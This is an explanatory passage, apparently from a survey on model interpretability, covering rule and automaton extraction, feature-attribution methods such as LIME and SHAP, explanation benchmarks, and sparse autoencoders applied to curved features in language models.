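The DNA problems have no known right answer to compare the rules with. The MONK's problems do, because their designers wrote the answers. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes them as the basis of a first international comparison of learning algorithms, which Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991), in *The MONK's Problems*, carried out at a summer school in Belgium in 1991. The inputs are 432 imaginary robots with six attributes, such as head shape and jacket colour, each with two to four possible values. There are three targets:

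- Problem 1: the head and body have the same shape, or the jacket is red.
- Problem 2: exactly two of the six attributes take their first value.
- Problem 3: the jacket is green and the robot holds a sword, or the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal. About 5 per cent of the training labels are wrong.

This comparison shows what happens when an answer chosen in advance suits some languages and not others. It does not test extraction from networks, because the methods learned directly from between 122 and 169 examples. The table gives the percentage of all 432 robots that each selected method classified correctly.

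| Method | What it learns | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Neural network | 100 | 100 | 93.1 |
| Cascade correlation | Neural network | 100 | 100 | 97.2 |
| AQ17-DCI | Rules, with a counting attribute | 100 | 100 | 94.2 |
| AQ17-HCI | Rules, with new attributes built from earlier rules | 100 | 93.1 | 100 |
| Assistant Professional | Decision tree | 100 | 81.3 | 100 |
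| AQR | Rules | 95.9 | 79.7 | 87.0 |
| mFOIL | Rules | 100 | 69.2 | 100 |
| CN2 | Ordered list of rules | 100 | 69.0 | 89.1 |
| ID3 | Decision tree | 98.6 | 67.9 | 94.4 |
| Always the more common answer | – | 50.0 | 67.1 | 52.8 |

On problem 2, ID3, CN2 and mFOIL did hardly better than a program that always answers "no". Written as a list of conjunctions, the target needs 15 rules, one for each pair of attributes, and every rule must mention all six attributes. AQ17-DCI's language suited the problem better because its standard list of extra attributes includes the number of attributes that take a given value. With that attribute, the target is a single condition, that exactly two attributes take their first value. The AQ group also reported only the versions it considered suitable for each problem, so it chose the language after seeing the problem.

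The search was an obstacle as well as the language. Assistant Professional divides an attribute's values into two groups, so it can test whether an attribute has its first value. A tree of such tests can stop as soon as the count of first values passes two or can no longer reach it, and it represents the target exactly with 41 leaves. The search did not find this tree from 169 examples and instead built one with 57 leaves that was wrong on nearly a fifth of the robots.

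Towell and Shavlik used the first two problems to test extraction, starting their networks from deliberately damaged versions of the correct rules. Their language expresses the second target as one rule with two conditions, that at least two of the six attributes take their first value and that it is false that at least three do. Whenever MofN learned the second problem, it returned the correct rules. But with 7 of the 15 damaged versions, the network could not fit its training data, and the charts of results omit these cases. A standard network with random initial weights did learn the problem from 47 per cent of the robots. Starting from rules made extraction easier, but slightly wrong rules could keep the network from learning.

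### When a shallow tree exists

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study when a shallow decision tree can approximate a target, regardless of how hard that tree is to find. The target c is any function with yes-or-no outputs, and H is the family of tests that a tree may use at its nodes. A tree's error is the probability that its output differs from c's on an input drawn from a distribution P, and its complexity is its depth.

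The main theorem assumes that H has bounded VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the tests in H can divide in every possible way, so a bound on it keeps the tests simple. For any such H and any c, exactly one of three statements is true:

- Under some distribution, no tree gets its error below a certain positive level.
- Trees can reach any accuracy under every distribution, but no formula based on the accuracy alone limits the depth they need.
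- There is a constant κ, which depends only on c and H, such that a tree of depth at most κ reaches any desired accuracy under any distribution.

Surprisingly, there is no case between the last two in which trees must get slowly deeper as the required accuracy rises. Bressan and colleagues prove that if any limit on depth exists, then a constant limit exists too. For families of tests with unbounded VC dimension, they prove only a limit that grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

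A ball in ordinary space illustrates all three cases. If every test is a flat cut perpendicular to one fixed axis, no tree can distinguish points that differ only in the other directions, so some error remains. Cuts at any angle can approximate the ball as closely as desired, but the tree needs more cuts the closer the inputs lie to the ball's surface. If no inputs fall in a thin shell around the ball, a solid with a fixed number of flat faces can enclose the ball with its surface inside that shell, so a tree of fixed depth separates the two sides without error. Tests on one input at a time can approximate the diagonal boundary of x₁ > x₂ as closely as desired, but they also need more cuts the closer the inputs lie to the boundary.

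A tree of constant depth can still be too large to read. With n binary inputs, a tree that tests all of them is always exact, so every such target falls into the last case with κ at most n. This includes the parity of twenty inputs, whose tree has over a million leaves. The theorem also covers every possible distribution, which an auditor may not need, because a deployed model receives inputs from only some of them. A target with no general limit on depth can still have a small, accurate tree for the inputs that occur in practice.

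### Automata from recurrent networks

A tree over a fixed list of inputs cannot describe a model that reads sequences of any length. The usual choice for recurrent networks is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states, a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol, and a yes or no attached to each state. A recurrent network also reads one symbol at a time and updates its state after each, but its state is a list of numbers that can take an enormous range of values.

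Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. The trained network answers the first kind directly. The second kind is probably too hard to answer exactly, so the method approximates it in a loop:

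1. L* asks the network about selected strings and proposes a minimal automaton.
2. Another program divides the network's internal states into a few regions and treats each region as one state of a rough second automaton.
3. The program compares the two automata until they conflict, and then runs the network on the strings involved.
4. If the proposal is wrong about a string, L* receives that string as a counterexample and revises the automaton. If the rough automaton is wrong, the program splits one of its regions.
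5. The loop ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network. But agreement between the two automata at the end does not prove that they match the network, because both can be wrong in the same way.

The first test used the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of zeros and ones, such as all strings that never contain three zeros in a row. None needs an automaton with more than five states. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on each language, and their method recovered the correct automaton every time in under two seconds. They then trained networks on 54 randomly generated automata and recovered the exact automaton in 36 cases. In one of the others, the method stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. These are matched tests, like Pando's planted trees for the tree-voting baseline.

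A finite automaton can recognize balanced parentheses only up to some depth of nesting, because it needs a separate state for each number of parentheses still open. Weiss and colleagues trained two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, on strings nested up to 11 deep. Each automaton that L* proposed was correct to a certain depth, and each counterexample added one more level. Within 400 seconds the automata for both networks reached depth 8 and agreed with them on 99.98 per cent of the training strings. When random sampling supplied the counterexamples instead, the automata reached only depths 2 and 3, though they agreed with the networks on 87 and 94 per cent of the strings.

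A reader who saw only the final automaton and its score of 99.98 per cent would have little reason to suspect a misfit. The sequence of proposed automata is more informative. Each correction adds one level, which suggests that the network is counting. A single counter in the network becomes a chain of states in the automaton, so Weiss and colleagues' claim that all the complexity of an extracted automaton comes from the network is true only relative to the language of automata.

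The networks had not learned balanced parentheses perfectly either. One of the last counterexamples for the GRU showed that the network accepted an unbalanced string, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses was also perfect on its training and test sets, yet the method quickly found that it accepted "25.net". The method produced no useful explanation of this LSTM, proposing an automaton with 134 states and almost random accuracy before it timed out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network does, but the time-out is weak evidence for that, because L* also performs poorly on irregular behaviour when a reasonable automaton exists.

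### Networks that count

Whether a recurrent network can count depends on its design. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compared the formulas that LSTMs and GRUs use to update their states. An LSTM computes each number c in its memory as

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ c̃ₜ,

where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and the proposed change c̃ lies between −1 and 1. When both gates are at 1 and the proposed change is +1 or −1, the memory counts up or down by one, without a fixed ceiling. A GRU computes

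hₜ = zₜ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) h̃ₜ,

which is a weighted average of the old value and a new one between −1 and 1. The result can never leave that range, so with limited numerical precision the GRU cannot count indefinitely. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes that many people nevertheless treat the two designs as equally powerful.

Weiss and colleagues then checked whether training produces the counter. They trained an LSTM and a GRU on strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM handled these strings correctly up to n = 256, and in plots of its memory, particular numbers rose with each a and fell with each b. The GRU had no clear counter and made mistakes within its training range, accepting strings with one b too many once n exceeded 38. On a random test set, the LSTM scored 100 per cent and the GRU 87 per cent.

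The LSTM's procedure is short when written as a counter machine. Three states and one counter are enough to recognise all these strings, while a finite automaton that handles them only up to n = 256 needs 514 states. But the counter machine does not describe the network exactly, because the LSTM's gates do not close or open completely. The network might add 0.99 for each a and subtract only 0.98 for each b. This error builds up, and beyond n = 256 the network starts to reject correct strings and accept strings with an extra b. "It counts" is therefore a good explanation of the network for short strings but not for long ones, where its answers depend on the small error that the explanation leaves out.

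### Programs from transformers

Recent work extracts programs instead of automata. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small versions of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, into a dialect of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. One operation scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, another averages information across positions, weighted by those scores, and a third transforms the values at a single position.

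The first step is to translate the network into a program with exactly the same outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that such a program always exists if a simple linear operation can replace each of the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its activations. But the program has a separate variable for each path that information can take through the network. With four attention heads per layer, the construction starts with two variables, one for symbols and one for positions, and has 11 after the first layer, 56 after the second and 1,406 after the fourth.

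The second step makes the program readable. An automatic procedure cuts parts whose removal barely changes the outputs, then tries to replace the remaining learned matrices and functions with entries from a prepared library, such as "attend to positions holding the same symbol". Huang and colleagues accept the result if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, it gives the same top prediction as the network at every position that counted in training.

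The test tasks included finding the most common symbol, copying a string, and handling brackets nested to a limited depth. This choice follows from an earlier theoretical conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. The method often recovered a short program from models that handled longer inputs, but failed on models that did not. Several of the recovered programs matched algorithms that researchers had already proposed.

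This is a harder test than recovering rules that someone built into the weights, because these networks came from ordinary training and could have learned some other procedure. The tasks still come from research organised around RASP, so the successes are mainly evidence about problems that have short RASP programs. Huang and colleagues take the failures as a sign that the other models use more entangled mechanisms. That is plausible, but the assumption about normalisation also tends to hold for the models that handle longer inputs, which gives the method an advantage on the models where it succeeded. Where the assumption holds, the language always contains an exact program, so a failure there means that the program is too long or that the pruning missed a shorter one.

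## Feature scores and local linear models

A program extracted from a transformer describes a procedure that works for every input. Feature-score methods such as LIME and SHAP explain only one prediction at a time, in the form

g(z) = b + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ,

where b is a baseline, φᵢ is the score of input i, and zᵢ is 1 if the input keeps its value and 0 if the method removes it. When every input is in place, this is the baseline plus the sum of the scores: g(x) = b + φ₁ + … + φₙ. The form has no term for what two inputs do together, so any joint effect has to go into the separate scores.

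### Two functions with the same scores

SHAP's scores are Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts from the model's average output and reveals the inputs one at a time. An input's score is the change in the expected output when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent fair bits, the model computes x₁ AND x₂, and both bits are on. The expected output is 0.25 when neither bit is known, 0.5 when one is known to be on, and 1 when both are. The bit revealed first therefore gets 0.25 and the second gets 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, each bit scores 0.375.

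The additive function 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.5 also has an average output of 0.25 and an output of 1 when both bits are on. Revealing either bit adds 0.375 in any order. The baseline, the scores and the prediction all match those of AND, but the functions differ everywhere else:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | x₁ AND x₂ | 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.5 |

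Scores at a second input would separate them. At (1, 0), x₁ scores 0.125 under AND and 0.375 under the additive function.

The loss is worse for parity, which no linear function approximates usefully. With twenty fair bits, each Shapley score has a magnitude of only 0.025, even though flipping any bit changes the output by 1.

LIME computes its scores by switching random subsets of the inputs off, running the model on each altered input, and fitting the linear form by least squares, with more weight on samples closer to the original. For AND at (1, 1), suppose that switching a bit off sets it to 0 and multiplies the sample's weight by a factor t between 0 and 1. The fitted score of each bit is then 1/(1 + t), which ranges from 0.5 when all samples have almost equal weight to nearly 1 when only the closest ones matter. At t = 1/3 it is 0.75, the same score that LIME gives each bit in the additive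 function. The additive function's scores are 0.75 for every t, so refitting with a different t would distinguish the two functions.

### Shapley residuals

Shapley values have no setting like t to vary, but calculating them produces information that the final scores omit. Under AND, x₁ contributes 0.25 if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added second, and the Shapley value averages the two, which hides the gap. In *Shapley Residuals* (2021), Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues use such gaps to measure what the additive form leaves out.

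They write v(S) for the expected output when the inputs in S are known, and place the possible sets S at the corners of a cube with one dimension per input. Each edge adds one input to a set and carries the resulting change in v. The residual of input i takes three steps:

1. Keep the changes on the edges that add input i, and set all the others to zero. Call this list of edge values ∇ᵢv.
2. Find numbers vᵢ for the corners whose differences along all the edges, ∇vᵢ, come closest to that list by least squares. The difference in vᵢ between the full set and the empty set is the Shapley value.
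3. Subtract to get the residual, rᵢ = ∇ᵢv − ∇vᵢ.

All the residuals are zero exactly when every input adds the same amount regardless of which other inputs are already known. With two inputs, each residual's size is half the difference between that input's two contributions, so it is 0.125 for each bit under AND and 0 under the additive function.

Kumar and colleagues give the example of an imaginary admissions rule with the score g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. Applicants are admitted if they score above zero. A woman applying to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man applying there scores 2 and is admitted. If each variable averages zero and the two are independent, both of the woman's Shapley values are 0, because each variable contributes +1 when added first and −1 when added second. An auditor who saw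 only these values could miss the effect of gender, but the nonzero residuals would be a sign that the values leave something out.

The same cancellation occurs in a trained model. Kumar and colleagues fitted a small decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For one light reading at ten o'clock, the light raises the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The light's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −0.04, which makes the light look nearly irrelevant.

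A residual can also come from the data rather than the model. Of the two common versions of SHAP, the interventional version draws unknown inputs independently of the known ones, and the conditional version draws them from cases that share the known values. For example, suppose the model is x₁ + 3x₂, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is α. At (1, 1) the conditional version gives scores of 1 + α and 3 − α, with residuals of size 2α. The model is additive and has no interaction, so these residuals come entirely from the correlation in the data. Only the interventional version supports a claim about the model's form. Computing the residuals requires v for every subset of the inputs, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 inputs.

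### Eight methods as local fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that LIME, SHAP and six other methods all fit a linear model near the input. In their notation, the explanation of a model f at an input x₀ is

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)].

G is the set of allowed explanations (here, the linear functions), ξ is random noise that alters x₀, and the loss ℓ measures how far g is from f on the altered input. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in whether g must match the model's outputs or its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input feature.

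| Method | How it alters the input | What g must match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradients | Adds vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales the whole input by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Scales the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Switches off subsets, favouring small changes | Outputs |
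| KernelSHAP | Switches off subsets, with weights that yield Shapley values | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switches off one input at a time | Outputs |

The methods disagree about the same prediction because they approximate the model over different neighbourhoods. Han and colleagues add what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the worst-case error of the best function in G over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least d. This is because every function in G has an error of at least d on some input, and a neighbourhood can include that input. The theorem is useful because d measures how badly G fits the model. For AND and linear functions, d is 0.25, so every linear explanation of AND is wrong by at least 0.25 on at least one of the four inputs.

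When the model belongs to G, d is zero and a perfect explanation exists. Han and colleagues base their advice on this case. They recommend choosing a method that would recover the model if the model belonged to G. If f is linear with weights w and the inputs are continuous, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return w, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by its input. For continuous inputs, they therefore recommend using methods that add noise, or modifying the scaling methods so that they also return w. For on-off inputs, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion. For inputs with several discrete values, none of the eight methods meets this criterion.

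### When the model's form is unknown

The recovery rule screens out methods that fail in the easiest case, but it places no condition on what a method does when the model lies outside G. AND shows how much room that leaves. All three methods recommended for on-off inputs pass the recovery test. At (1, 1), with "off" meaning 0, Occlusion gives each bit a score of 1, because switching off either one takes the output from 1 to 0. KernelSHAP gives each bit 0.5, and LIME gives something in between that depends on t. (The earlier Shapley value of 0.375 came from averaging over a removed bit instead of setting it to 0.)

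The recovery rule gives no reason to prefer any of these answers, but a clear difference between them shows that the language does not fit. If the model were additive in its on-off inputs, all three methods would return the same scores apart from sampling error. Agreement is weaker evidence that the language fits, because with three or more inputs several interactions can cancel.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) is harsher about single explanations, arguing that they reveal nothing tangible about a model's decision function unless someone also guarantees that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. The AND example supports the underlying point, since the scores at (1, 1) identify the function only if the user already knows that it is additive. It also supports the paper's suggested remedy of providing more than one pointwise explanation.

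Han and colleagues' own experiments show that the choice of test matters as much as the choice of method. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the inputs that each method had ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best when those inputs were set to zero. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when Gaussian noise was added instead. In both tests, the methods that did best were those that alter inputs in roughly the same way as the test.

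### Coefficients as the right answer

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) compares methods for scoring features on logistic regression models, using each model's coefficients as the correct explanation. One measure is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the coefficients, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows this correlation for four datasets: home-equity credit applications (HELOC), adult incomes, diabetes diagnoses and generated data.

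| Method | HELOC | Income | Diabetes | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.876 | 0.986 | 0.973 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.319 | −0.047 | 0.868 |
| Gradient × input | 0.291 | 0.215 | −0.047 | 0.895 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.003 | −0.076 | 0.008 |

The perfect scores follow from algebra. A logistic regression outputs a probability p, and the gradient of p with respect to input i is p(1 − p)wᵢ. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every input, so the gradients always rank the inputs as the coefficients do. This is a matched test for gradients, and they would get perfect scores on any logistic regression.

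SHAP scores low because it reports how much each input contributes to a particular result, and the benchmark marks these contributions as errors when they don't match the inputs' weights. Suppose two inputs have weights of 2 and 1, and an applicant's values are 0.1 and 0.9. The first input has the larger weight, but the second contributes more to this applicant's score, 0.9 against 0.2. A developer may well want the weights, but an applicant asking about one decision has more use for the contributions.

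A small change in settings can move a method from one group to the other. Agarwal and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients without its usual final step, which multiplies the result by the input. With that step and an all-zero starting point, Integrated Gradients would rank a logistic regression's inputs exactly as gradient × input does, and its score on HELOC would fall from 1.000 to 0.291. They also ran LIME with small Gaussian noise around the input, a version Han and colleagues call C-LIME. This is why LIME agrees with the gradient methods here but with SHAP in Han and colleagues' experiments.

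OpenXAI also has a test that needs no known answer. It adds Gaussian noise to the inputs that a method scores highest and measures how much the prediction changes. On HELOC, the average change is 0.076 for plain gradients and LIME, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random scores. These results do not independently support the ranking, because Han and colleagues had found that noise of this kind favours gradients.

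The generated data form well-separated clusters, each with its own planted list of influential inputs. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the most accurate possible model must follow these lists. Lee and colleagues object that a trained model may fall short of the most accurate one, but their objection does not affect the rank correlations above, which use the trained models' own coefficients.

### Planted shapes in images

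Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, include problems that a linear model cannot solve. Their images contain shapes made of four blocks, a T and an L, on a noisy background. In the linear task, each shape has a fixed position, and the class depends on which shape is present. A second task multiplies the shape into the background instead of adding it, and a third moves and rotates the shape at random. In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. In every task, the right explanation is the set of pixels that make up the shapes.

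Clark and colleagues tested sixteen methods on three types of model and found that none was best overall. When neighbouring background pixels were correlated, a Laplace filter, which highlights edges in an image without using the model, beat nearly every method on the XOR task and on the task with moving shapes. They advise some caution about the result with moving shapes, which had to be unusually conspicuous for the models to learn the task.

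PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods designed to ignore irrelevant background signals, did well on the linear task and best of all on XOR, but worse when the shapes moved. Clark and colleagues suggest that these methods learn the complete pattern of both shapes, which in the XOR images is exactly the planted answer.

XAI-TRIS correlates the background to create suppressor variables, which are inputs that have no relation to the class by themselves but help the model cancel noise. Suppose that pixel 1 shows the signal plus noise and pixel 2 shows only the noise. A good model computes x₁ − x₂, and its gradients are 1 and −1. These gradients are a perfect explanation when judged against the model's coefficients, as in OpenXAI. XAI-TRIS measures the share of the total importance that falls on the planted shape, so if only pixel 1 belongs to the shape, the same explanation scores 50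 per cent. Clark and colleagues defend their standard by arguing that users often expect an explanation to identify features that are truly related to the target. That is a reasonable aim for a scientist studying the data, but an auditor needs to know that the model uses pixel 2.

As in the five-bit example, a method can get a perfect score on XOR just by identifying the right inputs. It only needs to highlight both shapes, even though the same highlighting would also fit a model that responds only when both shapes are bright.

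### Scores for pairs

A natural extension is to add a score for each pair of inputs. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) tests pair scores on eight planted functions of eight inputs, including an additive function, one built on XOR, and the three-way product 10x₁x₂x₃. The benchmark compares pair-score methods with one another, not LIME with SHAP, by measuring how many of the truly interacting pairs appear at the top of each method's list.

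When the planted function itself was the model, k-SII, which extends Shapley values to pairs, found every pair, and Oh's own method found 99.8 per cent. On models trained on data from the planted functions, k-SII found 94 to 95 per cent and Oh's method found 86 to 91 per cent. Friedman's H-statistic, an older measure that ranks pairs over a whole dataset, was perfect on the planted functions. On the trained models, it was perfect for random forests but fell to 54 per cent for boosted trees and 15 per cent for neural networks.

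Pair scores can also be ambiguous. With fair bits, the interaction score is −0.25 for x₁ OR x₂ when both bits are on, and also −0.25 for x₁ AND x₂ when only x₁ is on. x₁ is redundant in the OR case because x₂ is enough without it, but it has no effect in the AND case because x₂ is off. Oh therefore also labels each input as inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated or reversed. The labelling rule compares the input's effect by itself with its effect in context, and checks what the remaining inputs do without it.

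The sign and size of k-SII's scores for x₁ and its pair were never enough to distinguish redundant inputs from gated ones. Oh's labels were right in 86 to 88 per cent of all test cases, and a version of the same rule applied to k-SII's scores was right in 88 to 91 per cent. The improvement therefore came from the vocabulary rather than from a better way of estimating the scores. The vocabulary also suited the test, because Oh planted functions such as AND, OR and a gate, which the labels were designed to describe. On four real datasets, 45 to 57 per cent of the pairs of cases with nearly equal SHAP values received different labels, but these datasets have no planted functions against which to check the labels.

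## Sparse features in trained models

Scores for inputs, or for pairs of inputs, can show, for example, that the word "Dallas" affected a language model's answer, but not what the model computed from that word. Sparse-feature methods instead describe the activations inside the network, as sums of directions from a dictionary. This works well if the network itself builds its activations by adding up directions.

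### Overlapping directions

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network stores each concept as one direction in activation space and adds the active directions together. A contract in French might produce the activation 3d₁ + 2d₂, where d₁ is the direction for French and d₂ the direction for legal language.

A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to each other, and a network may have more concepts than that to store. Superposition is the proposal that the network uses more directions than the layer has units, and that the overlap is tolerable because only a few concepts are active at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. It also describes a tiny network that researchers at Anthropic trained to store 400 features in 30 neurons.

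Two neurons span a plane, so five evenly spaced directions are 72 degrees apart. A single active concept with strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its neighbours and a negative reading for the other two, so a threshold slightly above 0.31 picks out only the active concept. But if two concepts that are not neighbours are active together, their sum has length 0.62 and points in the direction of the concept between them. That absent concept therefore has a reading of 0.62, while the two active ones each have a reading of 0.19.

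### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers look for such directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a large collection of activations. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give the standard design. An encoder turns an activation x into N amounts, one for each latent:

z = ReLU(Wx + c).

A decoder then adds up the latents' directions in those amounts:

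x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N.

Training adjusts the matrix W, the constants b and c and the directions d to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most amounts to zero, and λ sets its strength. Each direction has length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the amounts and lengthening the directions. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest amounts instead of using this penalty. The largest SAEs have millions of latents.

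The explanation language of an SAE consists of sums of a few fixed directions, each scaled by a non-negative amount. It cannot express a relation between the amounts, for instance that the squares of two of them always add up to 1. Researchers usually label each latent by reading the texts on which it fires. The residual, x − x̂, can have structure of its own.

Perfect reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the right latents fired. In the five-concept plane, an SAE that has learned all five directions can reconstruct the sum of two non-neighbours in two ways. The true description uses both concepts at strength 1, for a total of 2. The concept between them, which is absent from the input, produces the same vector by itself at strength 0.62, so the penalty is lower for the wrong description.

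### One circle, many latents

Suppose a network stores the time of day as an angle θ on a 24-hour clock face, so that its activation is (cos θ, sin θ), and that all times are equally likely. The activation depends on one variable and has a total variance of 1.

Take first an SAE that may use only one latent at a time and has N evenly spaced directions. The best it can do is use the nearest one. If that direction is an angle φ away from x, the right amount is cos φ and the squared error is sin² φ. Averaging over all φ between −π/N and π/N gives a mean squared error of

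1/2 − (N/4π) sin(2π/N).

With 24 directions, the SAE explains 99.4 per cent of the variance. Each latent fires for one hour of the day, so a researcher who labels them will find 24 "features", such as "around 3 a.m." and "around 4 a.m.". Every label is accurate, but the labels don't show that the network has a single circular variable, or that 11 p.m. is next to midnight. The directions hint at this, because neighbouring ones have a cosine similarity of 0.97.

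An SAE allowed to use two latents at a time needs only four directions, pointing right, left, up and down, to represent the time of day. At 2 a.m., which is 30 degrees from midnight on a 24-hour circle, it uses 0.87 of "right" and 0.5 of "up". The reconstruction is exact for every time of day. But the four latents are hard to label, since each fires for half the day and none of them means anything without the others. Turning all four directions by the same angle gives another exact solution, so two training runs can produce different latents that are equally correct.

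The penalty decides which of these solutions an SAE prefers. Suppose that it reconstructs every point exactly from the two nearest directions. The amounts then add up to an average of (N/π) tan(π/N), which falls as N grows:

| Number of directions | Error with one active latent | Average total amount with two active latents and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.01 |

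Even when four latents reconstruct the circle perfectly, adding more lowers the penalty. Michaud and colleagues saw this when they trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. The total loss fell slightly as the number of latents grew and each covered a shorter arc, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents.

### Curved variables in a language model

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more such shapes in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentences that differ mainly in one variable, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and plotted the model's activations along the few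 directions in which they vary most. The days lay on a circle, the years on a helix, and the colours on a curved bowl with hue running around it. Temperatures and ages lay along lines. Nearby points had similar meanings.

Bhalla and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these shapes by intervening on its activations. They computed the average activation for each day, or for each band of temperatures, and moved one sentence's activation in small steps along the straight lines between neighbouring averages. The model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly along the way, for instance from "Wednesday" to "Thursday". Bhalla and colleagues show this result in plots but don't give a numerical score.

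This is good evidence that the model uses the small space where the days lie. It is weaker evidence that the circle is the right unit of description, because a model that stored Wednesday and Thursday as two separate directions could also shift smoothly from one answer to the other.

Steering with a single SAE latent often works badly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is because it pushes the activation off the manifold, though they did not test single-latent steering for comparison. On the clock face, adding one unit of the 6 a.m. direction to midnight gives a point in the direction of 3 a.m. that is 41 per cent too far from the centre. To reach 6 a.m., an experimenter would also have to remove the midnight direction.

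### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues generalise the linear representation hypothesis so that an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds instead of a sum of a few directions. The original hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. Each manifold M lies in a flat space with some number of dimensions k, which is 2 for a circle and 3 for a helix. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent it:

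- Capture: one fixed group of at most k latents reconstructs every point of the manifold to within a small error ε.
- Shattering: each latent covers its own patch of the manifold, and few of them fire together.
- Dilution: many latents with overlapping patches fire at each point, and no group of k latents accounts for the whole.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. The SAE with 24 latents and one active at a time shatters the clock face. If it had 200 latents and a dozen were active at any hour, it would dilute the clock face.

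Capture is harder for an SAE than the definition suggests. An SAE adds non-negative amounts of its directions, so two latents reach only the wedge between their directions, and covering a circle around the origin takes at least three. (The constant b could shift the circle into the wedge, but the SAE must use the same constant for every other manifold.) Bhalla and colleagues prove that low error guarantees capture if the dictionary contains k latents that span the right space and the cosine similarity between any two of its directions is below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. For a circle the limit is 1/3. None of the SAEs in the clock example meets this condition, not even the exact one with four directions, because opposite directions have a similarity of −1. The theorem also assumes an idealised encoder instead of the trained one.

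The measurements on Llama do not depend on such fine distinctions. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and analysed those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For each manifold, they picked latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained most of what remained, and measured how well the chosen group reconstructed the manifold. The score kept rising well past k latents before it levelled off. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. (On artificial data, where they could vary the number of active latents, an intermediate number gave capture and a high one gave dilution.)

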